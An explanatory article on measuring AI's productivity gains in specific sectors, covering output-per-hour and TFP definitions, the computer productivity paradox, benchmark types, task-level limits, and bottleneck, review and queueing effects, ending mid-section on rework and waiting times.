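# Measuring AI productivity gains in specific sectors

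## Productivity, output and the claim a sector benchmark makes

Productivity is the ratio of what an economy, an industry or a firm produces to the labour, machinery and materials it uses. When productivity grows, people can have more goods and services without working longer hours. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report from the body that advises the US government on science, calls productivity growth the most important determinant of long-run living standards.

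Governments and AI companies now want to measure how much AI adds to productivity in each sector. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which has been given this work, the US government's AI plan calls for measuring "how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks" in several domains. A sector benchmark is a standard measure or test built for this purpose. It supports a claim such as "AI has raised productivity in this industry by X percent", and that claim can only be as good as the definition of productivity it uses.

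### Output per hour

In official statistics the word has a settled meaning. The definitions here follow BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the methods handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the US figures. The most common measure is labour productivity:

$$\text{labour productivity} = \frac{\text{real output}}{\text{hours worked}}$$

Hours worked covers everyone in the industry, including the self-employed and unpaid family members. It includes coffee breaks, travel between job sites and time when the machines are down, but not paid holidays. So an employee who finishes a report an hour early and waits for the next one still counts as working during that hour. Time saved on a task lowers the denominator of labour productivity only if people work fewer hours.

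Output, the numerator, is harder to measure. Nobody can add tonnes of steel sheet to boxes of bolts, so statisticians usually start with sales in dollars and remove the change in prices using a price index called a deflator. If a sector's sales rise by 5 percent in a year and its prices rise by 3 percent, its real output has grown by about 2 percent. BLS usually deflates each product line separately and then combines the growth rates, weighting each product by its average share of total value in the two periods. Sometimes it uses physical quantities instead.

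If the deflator rises two percentage points too fast, measured productivity growth comes out about two points too low. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer from the think tank RAND, gives the smartphone as an example. A new model costs more than the old one but also does more, and statisticians who miss the improvement overstate inflation and understate output.

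Output can also be measured in several ways. Gross output is everything an industry sells. Sectoral output, which BLS uses for most of its industry figures, leaves out sales between firms in the same industry to avoid double counting. Value added is gross output minus all the energy, materials and services used to produce it. BLS uses value added for the broad business sectors, and the value added of all industries sums to GDP. *Measuring Productivity* (OECD, 2001) says that labour productivity based on value added is the most commonly computed productivity statistic.

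The choice between sectoral output and value added matters for AI because many firms buy AI as a service. Suppose a hypothetical firm has sales of $10 million, purchases of $4 million and 100,000 hours of work. It sells $100 worth per hour and adds $60 of value per hour. It then drops 10,000 hours of in-house work and buys the same work from a supplier in another industry for $600,000. Sales per hour rise to $111. Value added falls to $5.4 million over 90,000 hours, which is still $60 an hour. In an industry made up of such firms, sectoral output per hour would rise 11 percent and value added per hour would not change. The arithmetic is the same whether the supplier employs people or runs an AI model.

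### What remains after counting the inputs

Labour productivity can rise for many reasons besides new technology. BLS mentions better skills, better management and larger scale, and also the plain fact of using more machinery, energy or bought-in services. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to strip out the part that comes from using more inputs. The method goes back to a 1957 paper by Robert Solow, the economist who later remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Solow wrote output $Q$ as a technology term $A$ multiplied by a function of capital $K$ and labour $L$:

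$$Q = A \, f(K, L)$$

Growth in $A$ is TFP growth. To find it, one takes the growth of output and subtracts the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share $\omega$ of the value of output:

$$\frac{\Delta TFP}{TFP} \approx \frac{\Delta Q}{Q} - \omega_K \frac{\Delta K}{K} - \omega_L \frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Suppose output grows by 4 percent, capital by 5 percent and hours by 1 percent, and that capital's share is 0.4 and labour's 0.6. The inputs account for 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 points of growth, which leaves 1.4 points for TFP. Labour productivity grows by about 3 percent (4 minus 1). The 1.6-point difference between the two figures comes from capital deepening, the increase in capital per hour worked.

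For single industries, BLS uses a longer version of the formula, called KLEMS. It subtracts the weighted growth of energy, materials and services, as well as capital and labour, from the growth of sectoral output. For the firm that replaced in-house work with a supplier, the $600,000 bill would count as an input, and the 11 percent gain would disappear.

The formula makes two strong assumptions: that markets are perfectly competitive, so each input earns what it contributes, and that returns to scale are constant, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. TFP is also a residual, so it includes whatever the inputs do not explain, such as new technology, scale, management, the movement of resources between firms, and measurement error. A 1 percent rise in TFP in a sector that has adopted AI therefore does not by itself show that AI raised productivity by 1 percent.

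The distinction between labour productivity and TFP matters in practice at the moment. Sytsma compared US growth in 2010–2019 with growth since 2023 and found that capital deepening rose the most, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, while TFP improved only modestly. The comparison is descriptive and does not isolate the effect of AI. But building data centres can raise output per hour through capital deepening, well before anyone gets more out of the same inputs.

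### From one task to a whole sector

Researchers measure productivity gains at four levels. For a task, they time or grade one piece of work, such as a draft letter. For a worker, they measure everything the person gets done in an hour or a week. For a firm, they measure what it delivers from all its staff and other inputs, and for a sector, they measure the combined output of all its firms.

Productivity gains for individual tasks and workers are often large. In one study Sytsma reports, customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. In another, management consultants with AI completed 12 percent more tasks and finished them 25 percent faster. Yet the National Academies judged in 2025 that the effect on aggregate productivity had so far been minimal, and attributed this to low adoption. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) still described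 the overall evidence as "fairly muted", and noted that several small-scale studies show clear gains but a few show none.

Low adoption is only part of the explanation, because other factors affect the result at each level from task to sector. A doctor who writes up her notes in half the time has sped up one task, but whether she sees more patients depends on how much of her day the notes took and what she does with the time she saves. Whether the hospital treats more patients also depends on beds and nurses. If it does treat more, they may be patients whom another hospital would otherwise have treated, in which case the sector's output has not risen. Sytsma makes the same point about TFP: higher productivity at individual firms, even many of them, raises the economy-wide figure only if the improvements spread or resources move to the most efficient firms.

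A sector's productivity figure can rise without any firm getting better if the better firms take business from the worse ones. A sector average can also hide large differences between industries. According to the National Academies, almost all total factor productivity growth in US manufacturing between 1987 and 2019 came from one industry, computers and electronics, so a furniture maker would learn little about its own industry from the manufacturing total.

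Some economists estimate AI's effect on the whole economy without waiting to observe it, using at least the share of the economy where AI applies and the size of the gain there. The results vary widely with the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula for AI's effect on TFP but reach very different conclusions. Estimates of exposure, the share of a job's or industry's tasks that AI could do or speed up, can't replace a measured gain. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* stresses that exposure doesn't guarantee higher labour productivity or job losses.

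### Capability tests, uplift studies and industry statistics

People use the phrase "AI productivity benchmark" for three quite different things.

In a capability test, researchers give a model some work and grade the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, compares the quality of a model's work with that of an expert. Its tasks come from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations, spread over the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) is also a capability test. It assesses whether models can do valuable tasks in four jobs, including management consultant and primary care physician.

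Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* tests AI agents on 480 tasks in law, consulting and investment banking. Mercor also sells expert-made datasets. A language model grades the finished work against checklists that experts wrote. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on the corporate law tasks with 67.9 percent, which is the average share of checklist items passed, not the share of tasks completed. The score uses no data on law firms' hours or output, so it doesn't measure output per hour.

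A high score is good evidence that a gain is possible, though how good depends partly on the tasks. Mercor ran five models on both the public GDPval tasks and its own extended set. Their scores fell from 79–86 percent on the public tasks to 58–65 percent on the extended set, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 moved from last place to first. Models can do even worse on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) raises the more basic objection that GDPval and the AI Productivity Index both judge the model in isolation, while the economic question is usually about people working with it.

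Uplift studies are experiments, usually randomized, in which researchers compare people's performance with and without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two that the AI evaluator METR ran with software developers. In the first, with data from February to June 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20 percent. METR began the second in August 2025 with newer tools, but considers its data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Unlike capability tests, uplift studies can establish cause and effect, though the measure is often the time people spend on a task. In November 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, opened a first draft of federal guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI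 stands for "super intelligence", which some US agencies now write instead of "artificial intelligence", and does not mean AI beyond human ability.

Industry statistics are the figures for output per hour and TFP that BLS and its counterparts abroad compile. They cover what an industry produces but not what it would have produced without AI, so they don't separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened that year.

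Presenting one kind of measurement as another leads to mistakes. For example, a model passing two thirds of a checklist does not show that it makes lawyers two thirds more productive. NIST treats this as a matter of construct validity, which is whether a test accurately measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and lists how to define and measure "AI-driven productivity" as an open question.

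### A claims office

The example from here on is an invented insurance office whose 100 staff together work 4,000 hours and settle 4,000 claims a week, so its labour productivity is one claim per hour. The office then adopts an AI drafting tool.

Some time later the manager announces that AI has raised productivity by a certain percentage. Five questions decide what that percentage is worth, and they apply just as well to a figure for a whole sector:

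1. Is it output? The manager may have counted settled claims, or only drafts.
2. Compared with what? Last year's office is one answer, and the same office this year without the tool is another.
3. At what quality? A wrong decision, quickly made, is still a settled claim in the count.
4. After which costs? Besides the subscription there is the time that staff spend on training, checking and new procedures.
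5. Who gains if it is high? The vendor, the manager and the staff may each have a reason to prefer one number to another.

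## The computer productivity paradox and what resolved it

Economists have already debated whether computers raised productivity. In *We’d better watch out*, a book review for the *New York Times*, Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He complained that productivity growth had slowed, in Japan as well as in the United States, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution.

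*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that US labour productivity growth slowed from 2.9 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1 percent a year after that. TFP growth fell from 1.9 percent a year to 0.2 percent. Meanwhile, Griliches (1994) calculated in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that computers rose from less than 1 percent of business investment in durable equipment in 1960 to 11 percent in 1992.

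People often treated the question of why productivity growth slowed after 1973 as the same question as why computers did so little to speed it up again. Zvi Griliches, a Harvard economist who specialised in productivity measurement, later called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". Computers can raise productivity while other factors slow its growth, and in that case the national figure is a poor guide to the effect of computers.

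### Too small to show up

It helps to ask first how large an effect anyone should have expected. Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, did the sum for the US economy. The stock of information technology was worth about 10 percent of GNP, a close relative of GDP, and had taken about 30 years to build up. If it earned a return of 20 percent, its contribution to growth was

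$$\frac{10\% \times 20\%}{30\ \text{years}} \approx 0.07\%\ \text{a year}$$

Any return on computers between −20 and +40 percent would have changed annual growth by at most about 0.1 percentage points, too little to detect among the economy's ordinary fluctuations. Formal growth accounting gave somewhat larger effects in the estimates Triplett reviews, around 0.2 points a year, or 0.3 to 0.4 if computers earned unusually high returns.

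Computers' small share of the capital stock explains much of the paradox for the economy as a whole, but less of it for the industries that bought the most computers. In insurance, that share was clearly large enough to matter. Attewell (1994), in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, cites figures from Stephen Roach of Morgan Stanley showing that information technology made up 38 percent of the capital stock of insurance carriers and 26 percent of that of banks, yet productivity in finance and insurance had been falling since 1973.

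### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations into four groups: mismeasurement, delay, redistribution and bad management. They are easy to tell apart in the claims office.

Suppose a claims office still settles 4,000 claims a week in 4,000 staff hours a year after adopting an AI tool. Perhaps claimants now get clearer letters and quicker answers, which the count of claims misses (mismeasurement). Perhaps the staff are still learning to use the tool and the gains will come next year (delay). Or perhaps the manager bought the tool because everyone else had one, and the staff spend the time it saves on writing longer memos (bad management).

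The office's gain could instead come from redistribution. Suppose it uses the tool to win customers from a rival of the same size. It now settles 4,400 claims in its 4,000 hours, and the rival settles 3,600 in the same number of hours. The manager can truthfully report a 10 percent gain, but the two offices together still settle one claim per hour.

Each explanation therefore implies a different pattern in the data:

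| Explanation | Firms that invest heavily | The sector's figures | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured output | Real gains, only partly visible in their accounts | Too low, especially in services | No catch-up unless the statistics improve |
| Delay | Costs come first | Flat or falling at first | Gains large enough to repay the early costs |
| Redistribution | Gains at the expense of rivals | No gain | Still no gain |
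| Bad management | No gain | No gain | No gain until management improves |

Brynjolfsson leaned towards mismeasurement as the explanation. Managers said they bought computers to improve quality, variety, speed and customer service, which productivity statistics measure worst. A clothing maker that adds colours and sizes will often look less productive than one that makes a single shirt, because its unit costs are higher and the statistics rarely count the extra choice as output. Cash machines could lower a bank's measured productivity, since customers who use them write fewer cheques. Sceptics replied that service had become worse by many measures, and questioned how much consumers gained from having six dozen brands of breakfast cereal.

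Redistribution was a serious possibility because firms used computers for purposes such as market research and trading on early information, where one firm's gain can be another's loss. A string of disappointing studies of firms and industries supported the bad management explanation. In one, Gary Loveman found that information technology contributed roughly nothing to output in 60 manufacturing business units. Another, of 138 medical supply wholesalers, found that those that invested heavily in computers did either very well or very badly, which suggests that the result depended on how managers used the computers.

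*Lessons from three decades of IT productivity research* (Schweikl and Obermaier, 2019) reviewed 86 studies of firms. Those with data from before the late 1980s mostly found no significant effect, while those with later data mostly found positive effects, sometimes with higher returns than on other investments. Delayed benefits fit this pattern better than redistribution or permanent bad management. If computers had only moved business between firms, the heavy investors should have gained from the start, and if managers had wasted the money, the later gains should not have appeared. But positive results at individual firms can't rule out redistribution in the later period, because a study that finds a gain at one firm may not measure the loss at its competitor.

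### Where the computers went

Griliches gave the mismeasurement explanation its best-known form. He imagined a scale of measurability running from wheat production to lawyers' services, and roughly divided the economy along it. He classed agriculture, mining, manufacturing, transport, communications and utilities as "measurable". He classed construction, trade, finance, other services and government as "unmeasurable", because statisticians had no real output measures or suitable deflators for large parts of them. The measurable sectors' share of the US economy fell from 48.7 percent in 1947 to 30.9 percent in 1990.

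Most computers went to sectors whose output is hard to measure. In 1992 finance, insurance and real estate alone accounted for 38 percent of business investment in computers, and manufacturing, where output is easier to measure, for 20 percent. Counting purchases by consumers and government, 77 percent of computer spending went to uses whose output is hard to measure. Computers of that period suited these sectors because they were good at keeping records and processing transactions, which is much of what banks, insurers and retailers do. It is hard to say what one unit of that work is. Griliches thought the productivity effects were probably real but largely invisible in the data. Cash machines, for instance, saved bank customers a lot of time that did not show up in any statistic. He was less sure that the growth of the securities industry was a real gain, because it might have redistributed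 wealth rather than created it.

Better measurement can change productivity figures a great deal. In 1988, Martin Baily and Robert Gordon revised the official treatment of finance, insurance and real estate. Their corrections added 2.3 percent a year to the sector's productivity growth between 1973 and 1987, which is a huge change by the standards of productivity statistics.

Triplett, who had been chief economist at the agency that compiles US GDP, agreed that the error probably ran in the right direction to explain the slowdown but doubted that it was big enough. Poor measurement can explain a slowdown only if the errors or the badly measured sectors grew after 1973. He saw little evidence that the errors had grown, and services had expanded too little and too gradually to account for the abrupt drop in productivity growth. He also cited work by Kevin Stiroh in which TFP growth fell as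 computer use rose even in industries such as stone, clay and glass, where output is not known to be especially hard to measure.

Better measures do not always show higher productivity. An alternative measure for banking showed TFP falling while official labour productivity was rising sharply. The cash machine illustrates how this can happen. It handled a transaction for about half the cost of a human teller, but customers made smaller transactions and about twice as many of them, so the bank saved little or nothing. A benchmark that counted transactions would have recorded a large productivity gain.

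I think mismeasurement can hide much of computers' effect on productivity in services, but it can't explain the productivity slowdown after 1973.

### Electricity and the case for delay

The economist Paul David made the best-known argument that computers' productivity gains were delayed in 1990, when he compared the computer with the electric motor. He wrote that electrification did not affect productivity growth in American factories until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

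The delay was largely due to the physical design of factories. Older factories carried power from a steam engine or waterwheel to the machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts. Owners who adopted electricity often kept this equipment and the factory's layout, and used each motor to turn a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. The building no longer had to support the shafts, so it could be light and on a single floor. The owner could arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and could alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

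But this worked best in a new factory, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still ran. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, found the same obstacle in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, where established manufacturers' earlier investments in older technology kept them from taking full advantage of electricity. The equivalent in the claims office would be giving every clerk the AI tool and leaving all the forms, approvals and hand-overs unchanged.

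When the gains came, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. David and Wright compare this broad growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise. They contrast it with the 1970s and 1980s, when productivity growth appeared in scattered industries, like mushrooms.

They don't credit electricity alone, though. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Power had also become cheaper. So even in the standard example of a technology that transformed a sector, the sector's productivity figure combines the effects of several causes from the same decade.

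Triplett doubted that electricity was a useful analogy for computers. Appeals to delay are also hard to test, because a technology that will raise productivity in ten years can look the same today as one that never will. The argument becomes testable only if its supporters say roughly when and where the gains should appear.

### The acceleration of the late 1990s

US productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in labour productivity between the two halves of the decade to information technology. This estimate includes both capital deepening, as businesses used much more of the technology, and TFP growth in the computer industry, as manufacturers became more efficient at producing it.

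*Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) attributes a rise of nearly two percentage points in annual total output growth since the early 1990s to rapid investment, a surge in hours worked and faster TFP growth. Computer prices fell by nearly 28 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, and firms responded by buying far more machines. Jorgenson and Stiroh estimate that computer hardware's contribution to growth rose more than fivefold, to 0.46 percentage points a year. This fits the earlier arithmetic about small shares, since the effect became large enough to notice once firms had enough computers.

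Growth accounting, however, assumes that every input produces enough to cover its cost, so it doesn't separate good purchases from bad ones. If a firm bought a thousand useless computers, the estimated contribution of computers would go up, and the waste would appear as lower TFP.

Comparisons between industries come closer to a test. In 2002 Stiroh found that the industries that used information technology most intensively had larger productivity gains than the rest, and he traced virtually all of the acceleration to industries that either made the technology or used it heavily. Triplett and his Brookings colleague Barry Bosworth found that labour productivity in services, which had lagged for decades, grew about as fast after 1995 as in the economy as a whole. Evidently, a large improvement could show up in the statistics even in the sectors Griliches had called unmeasurable.

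In 2001, the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, gave computers less credit for the acceleration in productivity growth. It traced nearly all of the net acceleration to six sectors: retail, wholesale, securities, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. In the other roughly 70 percent of the economy, small gains and losses cancelled out, although many firms there had also invested heavily in computers. In retail, McKinsey gave much of the credit to Walmart, whose efficiency forced competitors to improve. That efficiency came partly from using computers to run its supply chain, but also from large stores and good management.

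Results like this are net figures. If ten sectors each add 0.1 points to growth and ten others each subtract 0.1, the twenty together contribute nothing, even though half of them have improved. A small group of sectors can therefore account for all of an acceleration while many others also improve. Still, buying computers was clearly not enough by itself to raise productivity.

### The return of the paradox

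By the early 2000s, many economists considered the paradox resolved. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) questioned whether this was true in manufacturing. They measured the share of investment that went into computers in each of 387 US manufacturing industries, then compared the industries' productivity, measured as real shipments per worker, from 1980 to 2009.

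Industries one standard deviation higher in computer investment gained about 10 percent in productivity per decade relative to the others, but almost the whole effect comes from the 28 industries that produce computers and related equipment. Among the other 359, which only use computers, the advantage peaked at a few percentage points in the late 1990s, shrank after 2001 and was gone by 2009.

Acemoglu and colleagues also measured the use of 17 advanced technologies, such as computer-controlled machine tools and robots. Labour productivity did rise relatively fast in the industries that used these technologies most, until the late 1990s. The measured effect therefore depends partly on what counts as adopting the technology. The same problem arises with AI, where "adoption" can mean anything from a few chatbot subscriptions to a redesigned business.

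The more awkward finding is that the gains came from employment falling faster than output. Output in the industries that use computers fell relative to other industries, though they should have been able to sell more if computers cut their costs. For example, if the claims office goes from settling 4,000 claims in 4,000 hours to 3,600 claims in 3,200 hours, its productivity rises by 12.5 percent even though it settles fewer claims.

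Sales in current dollars also fell in relative terms, so mismeasurement seems unlikely to explain the relative fall in real output. Price indexes that miss improvements in quality make real output look too low, but they don't affect sales in current dollars.

The study covers only manufacturing, where a minority of computer investment took place. Because it compares industries with one another, it would miss any gain that computers brought to all of them equally. It also can't establish why output fell. Still, its results make it hard to claim that computers brought a productivity revolution to the factories that used them. The boom had also faded by then, with US labour productivity growth falling from an average of 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2010 to 1.1 percent from 2010 to 2018, according to Schweikl and Obermaier.

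The paradox was only partly resolved. Computers were at first too small a part of the economy to show up in productivity statistics, many of their benefits went unrecorded, and firms took years to learn how to use them. Their contribution to productivity growth was visible by the late 1990s, but economists still dispute how much of it came from using computers rather than making them.

### What carries over to AI

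Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson have called the situation with AI a "redux" of the Solow paradox. They argue that optimism about a technology and disappointing statistics can both be right, particularly while firms are reorganising around it. That is plausible, but a sector benchmark has to distinguish such a technology from one that has simply failed, and the history of computers offers some practical help.

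The easiest precaution is to estimate the size of the effect before looking for it. Suppose firms in a sector spend 1 percent of the value of their output on AI, and every dollar saves them $1.50 in other costs. The net gain is 0.5 percent of output. If adoption takes three years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, and a sector's productivity can easily change by more than that for unrelated reasons. The gain probably wouldn't be detectable in a benchmark based on sector statistics, even though the investment returned 50 percent.

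Productivity figures should also separate the makers of AI from its users. Otherwise, chip makers could raise the total for manufacturing during an AI boom, as computer makers did before them. A benchmark should report output and hours as well as output per hour, so that readers can see whether a sector is producing more or only shrinking.

The timetable of earlier technologies is a less reliable guide to AI. Electrification required new factories, and computers had to become cheap before they could spread. Firms can run AI on equipment they already have, so adoption could be much quicker, although redesigning procedures and retraining people will still take time.

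AI may also differ from computers in the kind of work it leaves for people. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that earlier digital tools mostly sped up calculation and access to information. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong input, but its arithmetic was reliable, and a source found online was the same as the one in the library. AI produces the analysis, text or code itself, and its mistakes can look correct. Someone accountable for the result then has to check it, which takes time and much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this a "verification tax", and the net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it.

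Frey's example is an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court, which contained fabricated citations and other AI errors. The firm's reviewers missed the mistakes, and opposing counsel found them. Frey expects AI to do best where errors matter little and the output is easy to test, as in standardised customer support, and worst where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

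The contrast with computers is slightly overstated. Brynjolfsson had already warned in 1993 that faster information processing creates a bottleneck at each person in the chain. Frey's main evidence that checking can cancel the whole gain is METR's trial with software developers, which used tools from early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Better models make fewer mistakes, and software can do some of the checking. But people also give better models harder and more consequential work, so it is unclear whether the total burden of checking will rise or fall.

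The time people spend checking AI output can at least be measured. Official labour productivity already includes those hours, but a test that stops timing when the draft appears leaves them out.

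## Why faster tasks may not raise output

In the claims office, drafting takes 30 percent of working hours, and the new AI tool halves the time each draft takes. The vendor can truthfully advertise that staff write twice as many drafts per hour. But the office's output is settled claims, and the rest of the work, such as gathering evidence, phoning claimants and approving payments, takes as long as before.

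### The most a faster task can add

Let $s$ be the share of working time that a task takes up, and $c$ the fraction by which AI cuts the time for that task. A unit of output that used to take one hour now takes $1 - sc$ hours, so output per hour rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - sc} - 1$$

In the office, $s$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.5. A claim takes 0.85 hours instead of one, so output can rise by at most 17.6 percent, from 4,000 claims a week to about 4,700. Even a tool that produced every draft instantly would raise output by at most 43 percent, because the other 0.7 hours of work would remain. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component can speed up a whole machine.

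*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) cites a review that puts productivity gains from AI at 20 to 60 percent in randomized trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. If the office's tool cut drafting time by 15 to 30 percent, output per hour could rise by about 5 to 10 percent. Calculating that increase requires knowing both how much faster drafting is and how much of the week it takes up.

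If AI speeds up several tasks, their values of $sc$ add up. Time spent on any new work it creates has to be subtracted from the time saved. If each claim needs an extra 0.05 hours of checking, it takes 0.90 hours in total, and the ceiling drops from 17.6 to 11.1 percent. The formula also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. The gain could be larger if clearer drafts made approvals quicker, or if the office dropped steps that the tool had made unnecessary.

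Output reaches the ceiling only if staff turn every saved hour into more settled claims. For that to happen, later steps must be able to handle the extra volume, finished work must not need redoing, staff must spend the saved time on more work, and there must be demand for the extra output.

### When a later step sets the pace

Suppose a senior colleague has to approve every settlement, and the approvers can handle only 4,200 claims a week. The office settles 4,200 claims in 4,000 hours, a productivity gain of 5 percent. At 0.85 hours each, those claims need only 3,570 hours, leaving 430 spare hours, or about 11 people's working week. The manager could still get the full 17.6 percent productivity gain by cutting those hours, or most of it by training some of the 11 to approve claims. Cutting approval time by a tenth would raise the cap to about 4,670 claims, increasing output more than any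 further improvement in drafting could.

Software is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because developers leave a record at every stage. They write lines of code, save related changes as a "commit", and submit a set of commits for review as a "pull request". Eventually they package the project as a release that people can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools were of three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone. Together they had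 these effects:

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage. Autocomplete alone follows the same pattern, with 228 percent more lines of code and 10 percent more releases.

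Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and making design decisions. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code can't replace human effort at all. If the incoming work grows by a factor $A$ and human effort stays the same, the output of the stage grows by a factor of

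$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1 - \theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

Here $\theta$ is the percentage by which output initially rises when incoming work rises by 1 percent. If $\theta$ is 0.5, for example, doubling the incoming code raises the stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent, so writing code faster adds little after the first doubling.

The limit is so tight because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Demirer and colleagues call this assumption a significant simplification. In practice, developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

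The researchers also did not assign the tools at random. A developer may adopt a new tool just before a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To limit this problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Releases also vary in size, so if developers now put more into each one, the 30 percent figure understates the gain. Although 30 percent looks small beside a seventeenfold increase in code, it would be a very large rise in productivity for almost any industry.

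### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests per engineer that were merged, or accepted into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

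To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that the two effects together had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026.

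The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, in early 2026. Some of it may also be due to AI, for instance if better models helped everyone at the same time, but it's impossible to tell from the data. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's pull requests by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two alternative methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of adopting AI, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

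The additional pull requests seem to contain real work rather than the same changes split into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39 to 21 percent.

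A claims office could exceed its cap of 4,200 in the same way, by approving claims without reading them closely or by letting a second AI tool approve them. Whether that is a gain depends on how many mistakes the approvers used to catch. At the software company, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is reassuring, but He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain, and they could not measure what the additional code was worth to customers.

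The extra output also cost money. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost of tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. Still, $856 a month is small compared with an engineer's salary.

### Rework and waiting times

A draft that looks finished may come back. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that works through tasks one at a time as they arrive at random. Without AI, a task takes one hour on average and the times vary little. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, and in 85 percent of cases that is all. In the other 15 percent an error slips through, and the task returns and takes about another 2.3 hours. The average is

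$$0.5 + 0.15 \times 2.33 \approx 0.85 \text{ hours}$$

which happens to be the same as in the claims office.

But how long a task waits before anyone starts on it depends on more than the average. One very long task holds up everything behind it, and several quick ones may not make up for that, since the team is sometimes idle anyway. A standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average wait:

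$$W = \frac{\lambda q}{2(1 - \lambda m)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, $m$ is the average time per task, and $q$ is the average of the squared times, which gives long tasks extra weight. In this example, AI lowers $m$ from 1 to 0.85 but raises $q$ from 1.1 to about 1.63.

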